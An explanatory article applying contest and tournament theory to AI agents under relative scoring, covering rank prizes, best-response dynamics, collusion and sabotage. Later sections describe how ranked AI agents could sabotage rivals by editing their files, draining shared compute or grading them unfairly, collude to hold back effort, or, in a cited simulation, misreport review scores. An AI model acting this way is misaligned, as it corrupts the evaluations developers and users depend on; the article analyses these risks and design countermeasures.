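# How relative training and scoring link the efforts of AI agents

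## What does it mean for one AI agent's effort to affect another's?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that pursues a task over many steps by writing and running code, calling tools, searching for information and checking its own results. Developers often judge agents by comparison. A training algorithm may reward an answer for beating other answers to the same question, an evaluator may compare two models head to head and count wins, and a public leaderboard ranks models. When a score depends on a comparison, one agent's work changes the score another agent gets for its own work. Economists have studied this arrangement among people for about fifty years, in sales contests, promotions and the regulation of utilities, and part of their theory also applies to AI agents.

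Suppose a developer gives agents A and B the same software with 100 failing tests and scores each agent by the number of tests it repairs. If A repairs 70, it scores 70 however many B repairs. Now suppose the developer changes only the scoring rule, giving 1 to the agent with more repairs and 0 to the other. A's 70 repairs then score 1 if B repairs 60 and 0 if B repairs 80. Under this rule, B's repairs also affect how much A gains from further work. Ten more repairs would raise A's score from 0 to 1 if B has repaired 75, but would add nothing if B has repaired 60, because A already wins, or 95, because A still loses. Under the first rule, they would add ten points regardless of B's repairs. B depends on A's repairs in the same way.

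Effort here means the resources an agent or its developer can spend to do better, such as tokens, tool calls, search, compute or investment in training. Relative scoring is any rule under which an agent's score or reward depends on how others performed, such as a rank, a win rate or a deviation from the group's mean. An effort spillover is the effect of one agent's effort on another agent's score or incentive to exert effort. Spillovers can also occur without relative scoring. For example, two agents that edit the same files or share a compute quota can help or hinder each other even when the developer scores them separately.

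### The level of a score and the gain from effort

V(a, b) is A's payoff, its score minus the cost of its effort, when A exerts effort a and B exerts effort b. B's effort can directly raise or lower that payoff, which the first derivative ∂V/∂b measures. It can also raise or lower what A gains from a little more effort of its own, which the cross derivative ∂²V/∂a∂b measures. The two efforts are strategic complements if the cross derivative is positive and strategic substitutes if it is negative. *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models* (Cooper and John, 1988) defines both effects but reserves the word "spillover" for the effect on payoffs, a narrower use than the one above.

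A's best response is the effort that serves it best given B's effort, b. How it changes with b depends on the cross derivative, and the rate of change is −(∂²V/∂a∂b)/(∂²V/∂a²). The denominator is negative where extra effort brings diminishing returns, so A's best response rises with B's effort when the efforts are complements and falls when they are substitutes. The direction doesn't depend on the sign of ∂V/∂b, which shows whether B's effort helps or hurts A.

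The two signs can differ when agents share a task. Suppose A and B write one report, and each receives the report's full quality, 10√(a + b), minus the cost of its own effort. Nine units of effort cost A 15 points. If B does nothing, those nine units raise the quality from 0 to 30, so A gains by working. If B spends 16 units, they raise it only from 40 to 50, so A does better by leaving the work to B. B's effort has raised A's payoff (∂V/∂b is positive) but lowered A's gain from effort (∂²V/∂a∂b is negative). In Cooper and John's general version of joint production, a partner's input always helps, but the inputs are complements only if they reinforce each other strongly enough to outweigh the falling value of extra output.

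Under relative scoring, one agent's effort can also hurt another without changing the other's incentives. Suppose each agent's score is its own effort minus the other's, and effort a reduces A's payoff by a²/2, so that V = a − b − a²/2. Each unit of effort by B lowers A's payoff by one point, but A's gain from a further unit of its own effort is 1 − a whatever B does. Both agents therefore choose an effort of 1, which is a Nash equilibrium because each choice is a best response to the other. Each ends with −½, whereas both would have had 0 if neither had made any effort. Cooper and John note that, in general, when spillovers on payoffs are negative, agents would all prefer some common effort below the equilibrium level, though a designer who wanted the effort would not. Unlike a plain difference in efforts, a prize for the higher rank usually makes the cross derivative nonzero, and contest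 models can be used to find its sign.

The cross derivative also determines how a change in one agent affects the other. Suppose a cheaper tool would lead A to add one unit of effort if B's effort stayed fixed, and suppose each agent matches half of any change in the other's effort. A's increase then raises B's effort, which raises A's further, until total effort has risen by two units, with 1⅓ from A and ⅔ from B. If each agent instead moves its effort in the opposite direction by half of any change in the other's, A's effort still rises by 1⅓, but B's falls by ⅔ and the total rises by only ⅔.

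*Multimarket Oligopoly* (Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, 1983) found that firms competing with strategic complements will underinvest in fixed costs for strategic reasons. This reversed the prediction of earlier studies, which had always stressed excess capacity. The prediction changed because the paper considered effects on the marginal profits of established competitors, while the earlier studies had considered effects on the total profits of potential entrants.

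### Who responds

With AI agents, the actor that makes a best response may be a policy in training, a deployed model or a developer, and the word "strategic" fits some of these better than others. Here, an actor is strategic if it chooses its effort based on what it expects others to do.

A policy is the rule, stored in a model's parameters, that maps inputs to outputs. Reinforcement learning samples outputs, computes a reward for each, and adjusts the parameters to make better-rewarded outputs more likely. Under relative scoring, an improvement in agent B can change which of agent A's outputs earn a reward, and so change how later updates alter A's policy. A does not need to represent B or have any information that they are being compared. The updates may lead A to the policy a strategic player would have chosen, but they may also cycle or stop before reaching it. Relative reward alone is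 therefore not enough reason to call a policy strategic. This also applies to group-relative training, which compares sampled answers to the same prompt.

A deployed model's parameters stay fixed while it works, but its prompt can include the information that ten other systems are attempting the same task and only the best result counts. The model can then reason for longer, make more tool calls or choose a riskier answer. Experimenters can test whether this response is strategic by varying the description of the rivals, holding the task constant, and checking whether effort changes in the direction that the payoffs favour.

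Developers are strategic in the ordinary sense. They can read the rules of a leaderboard, watch competitors' releases and decide where to spend compute and staff time.

Evaluators sometimes don't account for the deployed model's effort. *ZeroSumEval* (Alyahya, Khan and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework in which language models compete at chess, poker, debate and security games. It rates the models with the Bradley-Terry method, which fits scores to pairwise results so that rating differences predict win probabilities. Alyahya and colleagues prefer this method to the Elo system used in chess because human players' skill varies, whereas they consider a language model's skill fixed by its weights. But a model with fixed weights can still spend more or less effort. The framework lets users wrap a model in a program with optimised prompts and repeated attempts, and Alyahya and colleagues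 expect that a more elaborate program could far outperform simple step-by-step prompting. The rating therefore measures the model together with the effort it has been set up to spend.

### Why designers compare agents

Comparing agents brings complications that scoring them separately avoids, but often no absolute score exists. Few people could assign a reliable number to the quality of an essay or a piece of advice, but many can pick the better of two. Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between answers from two anonymous models, relies on this ability. In 1981, the economists Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen made a related argument for contests among employees, which was that ranking people's output can cost less than measuring it.

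Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve, because scores bunch together at the top of the scale. Alyahya and colleagues argue that a test stays hard if the opponents improve too, and that rank matters more than the raw score because most practical evaluations aim to compare models. This is true for a customer who must choose between two models, but not for one who wants to know whether either is good enough, since a contest between two agents that both fail the task still produces a winner.

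The clearest mathematical argument for comparing agents is that it can remove shared noise. Suppose an agent's score is its effort plus shared noise, which affects every agent equally (a hard draw of tasks, a harsh grader, a slow server), plus its own noise, such as luck in sampling. If the shared noise has a variance of 9, each agent's own noise has a variance of 1, and all are independent, a separate score has a variance of 9 + 1 = 10. Subtracting agent B's score from agent A's cancels the shared noise and leaves a variance of 1 + 1 = 2. Without shared noise, a separate score has a variance of 1 and the difference still has a variance of 2, so comparison doubles the variance. A plain difference is less noisy than a separate score exactly when the shared variance exceeds an agent's own.

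A designer who knows the variances can do slightly better than either. In the noisy case, subtracting 0.9 times B's score leaves a variance of 1.9. With no shared noise, it is best to subtract nothing. Subtracting the average score of ten peers reduces the variance in the noisy case further, to 1.1.

Using the same numbers, suppose slacking lowers A's expected score by 2 and the noise follows a normal distribution. In a contest against an equal who works, A wins half the time if it works and about 8% of the time if it slacks, a gap of 42 percentage points. If A instead faces a fixed pass mark halfway between the two expected scores, working raises its chance of passing from 38% to 62% when the shared noise is present, a gap of about 25 points. Without the shared noise, the gap is 68 points. The contest gives A the same incentive to work with or without the shared noise, while the pass mark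 gives a stronger incentive than the contest only when tasks and graders are steady.

Yildirim (2026), in *Rating Multiple Agents with Career Concerns*, credits Bengt Holmström's 1982 work with the principle that a peer's output is useful to the extent that it filters out common shocks. But in Yildirim's model, employers pay workers according to what the ratings reveal about talent, and colleagues' talents are correlated. A strong peer therefore makes an agent look more talented but makes the agent's own good result weaker evidence of effort. When ratings are confidential and the noise is independent, the best rating penalises peer success if the agent's own output is precise and rewards it if that output is very noisy. Correlated noise strengthens the case for penalising peer success. Related models from one developer may resemble such colleagues, because the success of one is evidence about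 the others.

### When competition is the better incentive, and when joint reward is

*Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?* (Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux, 2024) brings five decades of this theory into one model. A principal, such as an employer or a regulator, wants two agents to make an effort she cannot observe. Each agent either works, which it would rather avoid, or slacks, and each agent's project ends in a high or a low result. The principal can pay bonuses but cannot levy fines. Under relative evaluation, an agent with a given result earns more when its peer fails. Under collective evaluation, it earns more when its peer succeeds, and under independent evaluation, the peer's result does not affect its pay.

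The principal minimises her wage bill by paying only for the outcome that best reveals effort. For each pair of results, Fleckinger and colleagues take the probability of that pair when both agents work, subtract its probability when one agent slacks, and divide by the first figure. The pair with the highest ratio should carry the whole bonus. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability 0.6 if it works and 0.2 if it slacks, and effort costs 1. Their formulas then give the following expected pay per agent:

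| Covariance of the two results | Bonus only if the peer fails | Bonus for own success | Bonus only if both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.04 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 1.67 |
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| −0.04 | 1.75 | 1.50 | 1.33 |

Competition works better when the agents' results are positively correlated, because an agent that succeeds while its peer fails cannot owe much of its success to shared luck. The joint bonus works better when the results are negatively correlated, and linking the agents' rewards gains nothing when their results are unrelated.

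The best scheme depends on how the agents' efforts affect each other's success, as well as on whether their luck is linked. The collective scheme is best if one agent's effort raises the other's chance of success, and the relative scheme is best if it lowers that chance. Fleckinger and colleagues call the helpful case "complements", but their condition there concerns the level of the peer's success, the counterpart of ∂V/∂b. Later in their survey, they give a separate condition for the cross effect, which covers projects where one agent's effort makes the other's more productive.

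Pure rank prizes do less well than the table may suggest, because a tournament always pays out and settles ties by a coin toss. With the numbers above, it costs 2.50 per agent, against 1.50 for a simple bonus on an accurately measured result. The tournament matches the bonus only when absolute measurement is badly inflated. At a covariance of +0.04, the grader would have to record two failures as two successes two-thirds of the time. Tournaments have another advantage where evaluation is subjective, because the principal owes the same prize whatever she reports and so gains nothing by marking everybody down.

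These cost comparisons apply only partly to AI, because a training run has no wage bill and the designer can set the reward to any number at no expense. The reasoning about which results reveal effort still applies, since it concerns information rather than money. The analysis of the game that a scoring rule creates also applies, provided the players are strategic.

Competition has a weakness in that game, because the agents do better if both slack than if both work. In the first row of the table, each keeps 0.25 after the cost of effort if both work. If both slack, each keeps 0.75, because one of them still sometimes succeeds alone and collects the large bonus. An agreement to slack would fail in a single round, since an agent gets 1.75 by working against a slacking peer and loses nothing by working against a working one. Agents who meet repeatedly and can see each other's effort may sustain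 the agreement by threatening to work hard against anyone who breaks it. Under a joint bonus, repetition helps the principal, because the agents do best when both work and can punish a slacker by slacking too. Fleckinger and colleagues conclude that collusion, mutual monitoring, repeated dealings and the danger of sabotage all favour collective reward. They cite a study of a fruit farm by Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2005), where the average worker's productivity rose by 50% after the farm replaced competitive pay with independent pay. Under the competitive scheme, the pickers had been able to watch each other and had held back together.

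## When does a rival's effort raise or lower an agent's own?

When a prize goes to the higher-ranked of two agents, a rival's effort changes an agent's chance of winning. Let P(a, b) be the probability that agent A wins when it exerts effort a and agent B exerts effort b. If winning is worth W more than losing, A's payoff is W × P(a, b) minus the cost of its effort. That cost doesn't depend on b, so the efforts are complements for A where ∂²P/∂a∂b is positive and substitutes where it is negative. The two standard formulas for P in contest theory give this derivative the same sign.

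### The tournament and the lottery

Lazear and Rosen (1979), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, add luck to effort. Each agent's output is its effort plus a random term, both random terms follow the same distribution, and the higher output wins. A therefore wins if its lead in effort, a − b, exceeds B's luck minus A's luck. If G is the cumulative distribution of that difference in luck and g is its density, then

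P = G(a − b), ∂P/∂a = g(a − b), ∂²P/∂a∂b = −g′(a − b).

The density g measures how likely the luck is to fall where a little more effort would change the winner. If the luck has a bell-shaped distribution, g peaks at zero and declines on both sides. The cross derivative is then positive if A is ahead, negative if A is behind and zero if the two are level. The workers in Lazear and Rosen's model choose how much to invest in skill before the contest starts, which resembles a developer's spending on training more than a deployed model's use of tokens.

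In the contest that the economist Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980, units of effort work like lottery tickets. In its simplest form,

P = a/(a + b), ∂P/∂a = b/(a + b)², ∂²P/∂a∂b = (a − b)/(a + b)³.

The cross derivative again has the sign of a − b. Kirkegaard (2024), in *Log-Supermodular Contests*, credits Fullerton and McAfee with a process that produces this formula. Each unit of effort gives the agent one independent draw from a common distribution of results, and the agent enters its best draw. An AI agent that generates several answers and submits the best one fits this process, as long as both agents draw from the same distribution and can recognise their best answer. An agent that generates 30 answers then beats one that generates 10 75% of the time.

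### Leaders and laggards respond in opposite ways

When a rival works harder, the agent more likely to win (the leader) works harder too, while the other agent (the laggard) works less. The two efforts are thus complements for the leader and substitutes for the laggard, a result that goes back to Dixit's *Strategic Behavior in Contests* (1987). Extra effort by the laggard makes the race closer, so the leader's next unit of effort is more likely to decide it. Extra effort by the leader makes the race more lopsided, so the laggard's next unit is less likely to matter.

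The two signs must be opposite because the two agents' chances of winning add up to one. If B's effort raises A's marginal chance of winning, A's effort must lower B's, and the reverse holds if B's effort lowers A's. Two agents competing for a fixed prize can therefore never both treat their efforts as complements.

Dixit worked with particular formulas, but Kirkegaard proves the same result for a much larger family of contests. He requires that extra effort do relatively more to reach a high standard when the agent is already working hard, which is true for most common distributions. He also assumes that each agent could reproduce the other's spread of results by choosing the right effort, though this may be harder for one than for the other. If one agent's results are inherently more variable, for example, the leader may no longer treat the efforts as complements.

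The Tullock formula gives an agent's best response to each level of effort by its rival. If the prize is 100, each unit of effort costs 1, and agents A and B exert efforts a and b, then A gains from more effort until its marginal return, 100b/(a + b)², falls to 1. A's best response is therefore √(100b) − b.

| B's effort | A's best response | A's chance of winning | A's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
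| 9 | 21 | 70% | 49 |
| 25 | 25 | 50% | 25 |
| 49 | 21 | 30% | 9 |
| 100 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

A's best effort rises with its rival's effort while A leads, peaks when the two are tied and falls once A trails. Near a tie, a small change in the rival's effort has almost no effect on A's. A spends 21 whether the rival spends 9 or 49, so an observer can't tell from A's effort alone whether A is ahead. The two agents' best-response curves cross where each spends 25, which is the only Nash equilibrium. Together they then spend half the value of the prize.

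Elo ratings show how quickly the incentive to improve shrinks as the gap between two agents grows. On the usual scale, A wins with probability P = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), where d is its rating lead. This is Lazear and Rosen's formula with ratings in place of efforts and noise from a logistic distribution. An extra rating point raises A's chance of winning in proportion to P(1 − P), which is largest at a tie. Ten extra points add about 1.4 percentage points to either agent's chance at a tie, but only about half a point at a gap of 400, where the stronger agent wins 91% of the time. If a rival 400 points behind A gains 200, A's benefit from improving therefore more than doubles, while if a rival 400 points ahead gains 200, A's benefit falls by almost two-thirds.

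An agent that commits to its effort first can exploit these responses. Suppose each unit of effort reduces B's payoff by 2 and still reduces A's by 1. If they choose at the same time, A chooses 22.2 units and B chooses 11.1. If A commits first, its best choice is 50 units, and B's best response is zero. If B commits first, it chooses 6.25 units and A reduces its effort to 18.75, which gives both higher payoffs than simultaneous choice. Dixit found the same pattern more generally, with the leader committing to more than its equilibrium effort and the laggard to less. Shogren and Baik (1992), in *Favorites and Underdogs*, tested this with people in a laboratory. Leaders who moved first overcommitted, and laggards often chose the best response.

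Possajennikov (2008) proves in *Commitment in Symmetric Contests* that committing to an effort level in advance gives no advantage between two equal players in a Tullock contest with the usual diminishing returns, because the best-response curve is flat where their efforts are equal. He also proves that commitment helps with three or more equal players.

### Weak agents, more rivals and more noise

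A gap in ability can reduce effort on both sides. With the prize still at 100, the Tullock formula gives these equilibria:

| Cost per unit of effort | A's effort | B's effort | Total effort | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pays 1, B pays 1 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50% |
| A pays 1, B pays 2 | 22.2 | 11.1 | 33.3 | 67% |
| A pays ½, B pays 1 | 44.4 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 67% |

When B becomes weaker, B works less, so A can work less too. When A becomes stronger, A works more and B works less, which widens the gap between their efforts. Kirkegaard finds both patterns throughout his family of contests, although the effect on total effort varies. A designer who wants more effort can therefore promise B, the laggard, a bonus for winning, which makes both agents work harder. Making the prize less attractive to A, the leader, also makes the contest more even, but here it would reduce total effort.

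Adding rivals makes each agent's situation more like a laggard's. With n identical agents in a Tullock contest, each agent's effort is 100(n − 1)/n², which is 25 with two agents, 22.2 with three, 16 with five and 9 with ten, while total effort rises from 50 to 90. With ten agents, each wins only 10% of the time, so each would reduce its effort if the others increased theirs. An agent in a larger field therefore benefits from visibly committing to more effort, because its rivals respond by reducing theirs. Dixit shows that any one agent will overcommit if no rival is more likely than not to win.

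The split of the prize money also affects effort. *The effect of competition in contests* (Baranski and Goel, 2025) studies contests without luck, in which the highest effort always takes first place. It cites a result of Fang, Noe and Strack for identical agents who know each other's abilities. More unequal prizes raise effort if its marginal cost falls as effort grows, and lower it if the marginal cost rises. For example, three such agents compete for a total of 100. If effort x costs x, each agent's effort averages 33.3 whether the winner takes everything or the top two get 50 each. If effort x costs x², the average is 5.0 under winner-takes-all and 5.6 with two prizes. The average cost is the same under both splits, but the single prize makes efforts more uneven, so that cost yields less effort when each further unit costs more than the last.

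Baranski and Goel then assume that each agent's ability is known only to that agent. Winner-takes-all gives the highest expected effort if marginal costs are constant or falling. Moving prize money to a high rank other than first can still lower effort, for instance if weak agents are common and costs are linear. When a score improves more and more slowly with compute, each extra point takes more compute than the last. Marginal costs then rise, so these results for constant and falling costs do not settle how to divide a prize among AI agents.

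Noise weakens incentives between equally matched agents. In Lazear and Rosen's model, each agent increases its effort until the marginal cost equals W × g(0), where W is the gap between the prizes and g(0) is the probability density of the difference in luck at zero. Suppose W is 100, effort a costs a²/2, and the difference in luck follows a normal distribution with mean zero. If the standard deviation is 10, g(0) is 0.04 and each agent chooses an effort of 4. If it is 20, each chooses 2. A designer can offset the noise by widening the gap between the prizes, as competitive firms do in the model.

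A different problem arises when there is very little noise. With a standard deviation of 4, the same condition gives an effort of almost 10, which costs nearly all of the expected prize of 50. Either agent would then do better to make no effort and rely on luck. Lazear and Rosen show that their equilibrium exists only if there is enough noise.

Noise can strengthen the incentive when agents are unequal. If A trails by 30 units of effort in this example, raising the standard deviation from 10 to 20 multiplies A's marginal gain by almost 15, because an agent that far behind needs luck to win.

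The Tullock formula can include an exponent r for how much effort matters relative to luck, which gives P = aʳ/(aʳ + bʳ). Two equal agents competing for a prize W then each spend rW/4, provided r is not too large. Elo ratings lead to the same formula if a tenfold increase in effort always adds the same number of points, and r is that number divided by 400. If ten times the compute added 100 points, r would be ¼, and each agent would spend 6.25 on a prize of 100 instead of the 25 it would spend if r were 1.

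### Contests that break the pattern

Many AI tasks have only two outcomes, success and failure, and this can make an agent's best level of effort independent of its rival's. Suppose A solves a task with probability p and B with probability q. If only one of them solves it, that agent wins. Otherwise, a coin toss decides the winner. A's chance of winning is ½ + (p − q)/2. Raising p by ten percentage points therefore adds five points to that chance regardless of q, so A's best level of effort doesn't depend on what B does.

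Kirkegaard (2023), in *Financial Constraints and Multivariate Incomplete Information in the Mixture Model of Contests*, derives a more general version. In his model, effort raises the chance that an agent's result comes from the better of two distributions. When two agents share those distributions, neither's best effort depends on the other's, but with three or more, efforts are always substitutes, even for a leader. If three agents attempt the pass-or-fail task, going from certain failure to certain success raises A's chance of winning by 67 percentage points when both rivals fail, but by only 33 when both succeed. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993) showed that excluding a very strong competitor can raise total effort in a contest without noise, but in the mixture model the organiser may do better to exclude a weak one.

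A stronger rival can also make both agents work harder. *Simple Equilibria in General Contests* (Bastani, Giebe and Gürtler, 2019) lets effort and skill combine in many ways and treats each agent's skill as uncertain. Suppose output is skill multiplied by effort, the prize is 1 and effort e costs e⁴/4. If both agents' skill is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, both choose an effort of 0.84. If B's skill instead lies between 0.5 and 1, both choose 0.93 in one equilibrium, even though A now wins only a quarter of the time. B's improvement makes close finishes more common when both agents' skill is high, which is when effort adds most to output. The paper also finds that greater uncertainty about skill and a larger number of contestants can raise effort in such models, contrary to the usual predictions.

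*Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (Sorokin and Matros, 2026) describes a contest in which one parameter determines whether more effort by the leader lowers the laggard's gain from effort, as it always does under the Tullock formula, or raises it. The paper's main example is research. Under strong patent protection, a leading firm's research makes the laggard's research less effective. If knowledge spreads through imitation, reverse engineering and staff who change jobs, the leader's research can make the laggard's more effective, and the laggard then responds to a stronger leader by doing more. The same could happen among AI developers if leading ones publish their methods or release their models' weights.

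#### When a rival's effort changes the prize or the cost

In the contests above, a rival's effort affects the chance of winning but not the value of winning or losing. Chowdhury and Sheremeta (2010), in *A generalized Tullock contest*, let these values depend on both agents' efforts. For two equal agents and a prize of 100, their formula gives the following equilibrium efforts:

| Payoffs | Each agent's effort |
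|---|---|
| Standard contest | 25 |
| The loser doesn't pay for its effort | 33.3 |
| Each unit of the loser's effort takes 1 off the winner's prize | 20 |
| Each unit of the loser's effort gives the winner an extra 0.5 | 28.6 |
| Each unit of the winner's effort gives the loser an extra 0.5 | 22.2 |

Removing the penalty on the loser's effort also changes the shape of the best-response curve. When the rival's effort is 9, 25, 49 or 100, A's best response is now 22.3, 30.9, 36.4 or 41.4, respectively. The efforts are complements for both agents, because an agent that is behind has no reason to save effort if its effort is penalized only when it wins. A training reward that penalized token use only in winning answers would have this structure.

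The last two rows of the table show that a helpful spillover can raise or lower effort. Its effect depends only on the difference between what the winner and the loser receive from it. If the winner and the loser both gained 0.5 from each unit of the other's effort, each would exert 25 units of effort, as in the standard contest.

Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, in *Contests with Rank-Order Spillovers*, reach the same conclusion for contests without noise, where the higher effort always wins. With a prize of 100 and no spillovers, each agent picks its effort at random, with every level from 0 to 100 equally likely, so the average is 50. Their formula gives a higher average of about 59 if the winner gains 0.5 more than the loser from each unit of the rival's effort, and a lower one of about 43 if the loser gains 0.5 more. Baye and colleagues also find that agents can settle on the same predictable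 effort only if the loser's own effort doesn't reduce its payoff. Otherwise, at any shared level of effort, one agent would gain by raising its effort slightly or by dropping out.

### What happens when agents keep adjusting

Equilibrium is a useful prediction only if agents can reach it. Suppose two agents take turns choosing their best response to the other's latest effort. Near an equilibrium, any deviation shrinks if the product of the slopes of their best-response curves is between −1 and 1. In the standard contest for 100 between equals, both slopes are zero at the tie, so efforts converge very quickly. Starting from an effort of 9, the next choices are 21, 24.8 and 24.9997, approaching the equilibrium of 25.

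*Best-Response Dynamics in Lottery Contests* (2023) proves that two identical agents always converge at about this speed and gives examples of unequal agents that cycle forever. *Best-Response Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs* (Ghosh, 2023) extends the convergence proof to identical agents whose marginal costs rise with effort.

Under the Tullock formula, efforts fail to converge if the agents are unequal enough. If each unit of effort lowers one agent's payoff k times as much as the other's, the slopes multiply to −(k − 1)²/(4k). The product is −0.125 for k = 2, so disturbances die out quickly, but it falls below −1 when k exceeds about 5.8. Suppose each unit of effort lowers A's payoff by 1 and B's by 8. The equilibrium efforts are 9.9 and 1.2, but if A starts at 9, its successive choices are 11.1, 7.6, 12.5, 1.1 and 13.6. B then drops to zero effort, so A wants to exert as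 little as possible, which leads B to compete again.

These swings occur because each agent jumps all the way to its best response. *Continuous-Time Best-Response and Related Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs* (2024) proves that agents converge if they move continuously towards their best responses, even if the agents are unequal. Small training updates resemble this gradual movement more than full jumps, although following a reward gradient isn't the same as moving towards a best response.

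A noisy contest for a fixed prize doesn't sustain escalation, because one agent's increase in effort eventually makes the other retreat. If effort is deducted only from the winner's payoff, each agent's increase encourages the other, but the increases shrink and efforts settle at 33.3. Escalation is stronger without noise. If the higher effort is certain to win a prize of 100 and effort is deducted from both agents' payoffs, each does best to exceed the other slightly until their efforts approach 100. One of them then does better to drop to zero, the other can cut back, and the climb starts again. Sorokin and Matros find a similar breakdown when a leader's effort reduces the laggard's incentive strongly enough. Adjustment then moves the agents away from equal efforts, and they can only be in equilibrium if they randomise.

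Two equal agents that treat their efforts as substitutes can also split into a leader and a laggard as they adjust to each other. Suppose an agent receives 100 only if it succeeds and its rival fails. If A succeeds with probability p and B with probability q, A's expected reward is 100p(1 − q). If the effort needed to reach p subtracts 100p² from that reward, A's best response is 0.5(1 − q), and both agents converge to a probability of one-third. If it subtracts only 40p², the best response is 1.25(1 − q), up to a maximum of 1. When B starts at 0.50, A chooses 0.63, B drops to 0.47 and A rises to 0.66. After four more rounds, A succeeds every time and B gives up, only because A adjusted first.

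### Doubtful assumptions for AI agents

The best-response curves assume that effort directly reduces an agent's payoff, but a deployed model loses nothing by using tokens unless someone penalizes it for them. If its payoff is the chance of winning, and more effort never lowers that chance, it does best to use its whole budget whether it leads or trails. The sign of the cross derivative then has no effect on its effort. The sign matters again if the scoring rule deducts points for tokens, or if the model must divide a fixed budget among several contests and can move effort from hopeless or safe ones to close ones. A policy in training is in the same position, since the reward doesn't discourage long answers unless the designer adds a penalty. Developers pay for compute and staff, so the assumption fits them best. Even for them, the models above omit sabotage, choices of risk and agreements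 to hold back.

An agent must also know enough about its rivals to tell whether it is ahead. In Lazear and Rosen's model, workers don't know who their rival will be, but they can work out the equilibrium because everyone has the same costs. In a Tullock contest, an agent needs only the total effort of its rivals, not their number or their costs. Language models get this kind of information in one of the games in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Zhang and Chen, 2026), where they repeatedly compete for proportional shares of a resource and each sees only the past state of the market as a whole. A model told only that it will be ranked has much less basis for choosing its effort, because the same increase in a rival's effort should make a leader work harder and a laggard ease off.

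Evidence from auctions casts doubt on the assumption that language models choose best responses. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) had models bid under rules that differed only in what the winner paid. A bidder does best to bid below the item's value if the winner pays its own bid, but to bid the full value if the winner pays the second-highest bid. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, included an intention to bid low in 66% of its plans under the first rule and 68% under the second. It bid between 82% and 88% of the value under both, and did much the same when the winner paid the third-highest bid. Gemini also kept its low-bidding plan under all three rules, while Claude's results were mixed. Newer models may adapt better. A model with this habit would exert the same effort whether or not the loser had to pay, although the best response to a rival's effort of 100 is 0 if the loser pays and 41 if only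 the winner does.

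## What can a ranked agent do besides work harder?

In the contest models so far, an agent chooses only how much effort to exert. To rank higher, an agent can also harm a rival's result or take more risk, and agents that compete repeatedly can hold back together to save effort. The ranking may then still identify a winner, even though the designer gets worse work.

### Harming a rival

When the agent with the higher output wins, lowering its rival's output by one unit helps an agent as much as raising its own by one unit. An AI agent could sabotage a rival by editing its files, using up a shared compute quota or giving its answer an unfairly low grade. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015) distinguishes sabotage from nastiness because a saboteur expects to benefit from the harm.

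Lazear (1989) argues in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* that when pay depends on comparison, a wider gap between winners' and losers' pay gives workers more reason to harm colleagues as well as to work harder, so narrowing the gap somewhat is efficient. Managers often defend equal pay as good for morale, but Lazear doubts this because better workers may resent being paid the same as others.

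In the earlier example of Lazear and Rosen's tournament, with a prize gap of 100 and effort costs of a²/2, two equal agents each exerted 4 units of effort because an extra unit of lead was worth 4 points. Suppose each can also sabotage the other by s units at a cost of 3s + s²/4, where the 3 reflects the risk of detection. Each then adds 2 units of sabotage, which reduces the other's output from 4 to 2. If the designer cuts the prize gap to 75, an extra unit of lead is worth 3 points. Each agent then exerts 3 units of effort and does not sabotage the other, so each one's output rises to 3.

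Compression works this well only if sabotage has a substantial initial cost. If sabotage cost s² instead, a smaller gap would reduce effort and sabotage in the same proportion, and output would fall. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite Drago and Turnbull's (1991) proposal to abandon the tournament where sabotage is a serious threat. Even that may not prevent sabotage. In a laboratory experiment by Charness and colleagues (2014), people sabotaged each other for a better rank although everyone received the same fixed pay.

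Evidence from sport supports the link between prizes and harm to rivals. When Spanish football raised the reward for a win from two league points to three, teams fielded more attackers and more defenders, and committed more fouls. Workplace evidence is thinner because saboteurs rarely leave records, but a survey of Australian employees found that they helped each other less when their pay depended on relative performance.

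#### The size of the field

Harming one rival helps an agent less as the field grows. When agent A improves its own work, it gains on every rival, but when it harms agent B, it gains only on B, and all the other rivals benefit too. Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, therefore calls sabotage a "small number" phenomenon. Under the Tullock formula with n equal agents, removing a unit of B's effort raises A's chance of winning by 1/(n − 1) as much as adding a unit of A's own. The two are equally effective with two agents, but with ten, sabotage is a ninth as effective because nine agents share what B loses.

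Having many entrants does little to discourage sabotage if only two have a serious chance of winning. Suppose each agent's chance of winning equals its share of total effort, A and B exert 40 units each, and eight others exert 2.5 each. A wins 40% of the time, and removing a unit of B's effort is worth two-thirds as much to A as adding a unit of its own. That ratio equals A's odds of winning, 40 to 60. If instead the highest output always wins and A is sure that B will beat everyone else, B is the only rival A gains from harming.

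The dilution also disappears when one act harms every rival. Harbring and Irlenbusch (2008) found no effect of tournament size on sabotage in an experiment where each act lowered the output of all opponents. An AI agent that slowed down a server used by all its rivals would likewise harm them all with one act.

Since the strongest agent is usually the main target of sabotage, talented people may stay out of a contest or avoid taking an early lead. A designer can respond by hiding interim standings, which increased early effort in a laboratory experiment by Gürtler and colleagues (2013). Giving a prize to everyone except the last moves the sabotage to the weakest agents. A designer can also include a competitor that nobody can harm, such as a set of stored answers, which an agent can beat only by doing better itself. Lazear suggested keeping contestants apart, which for AI agents would mean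 giving each one its own copy of the files and its own quota.

Companies can harm a rival more subtly by hiring away its staff. *Costly Sabotage*, an article from the European Corporate Governance Institute, summarises a study of American firms that pay their chief executives for outperforming named peers. Those firms hired away more employees from the peers, especially skilled staff with long service. The poaching increased immediately after a firm added a rival to its comparison group. The rival did not poach back, which counts against the explanation that both firms simply needed the same people. Poaching can benefit the chief executive even if it hurts the firm, as long as it hurts the peer more.

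#### Reviewers who compete with authors

At large machine-learning conferences, many reviewers also submit their own papers. *When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates such a conference with 500 agents in five research areas. Four reviewers score each paper, and the top 27% in each area are accepted. A reviewer can report a score two levels below its honest opinion, at a 1% risk of an audit that leads to a two-round ban.

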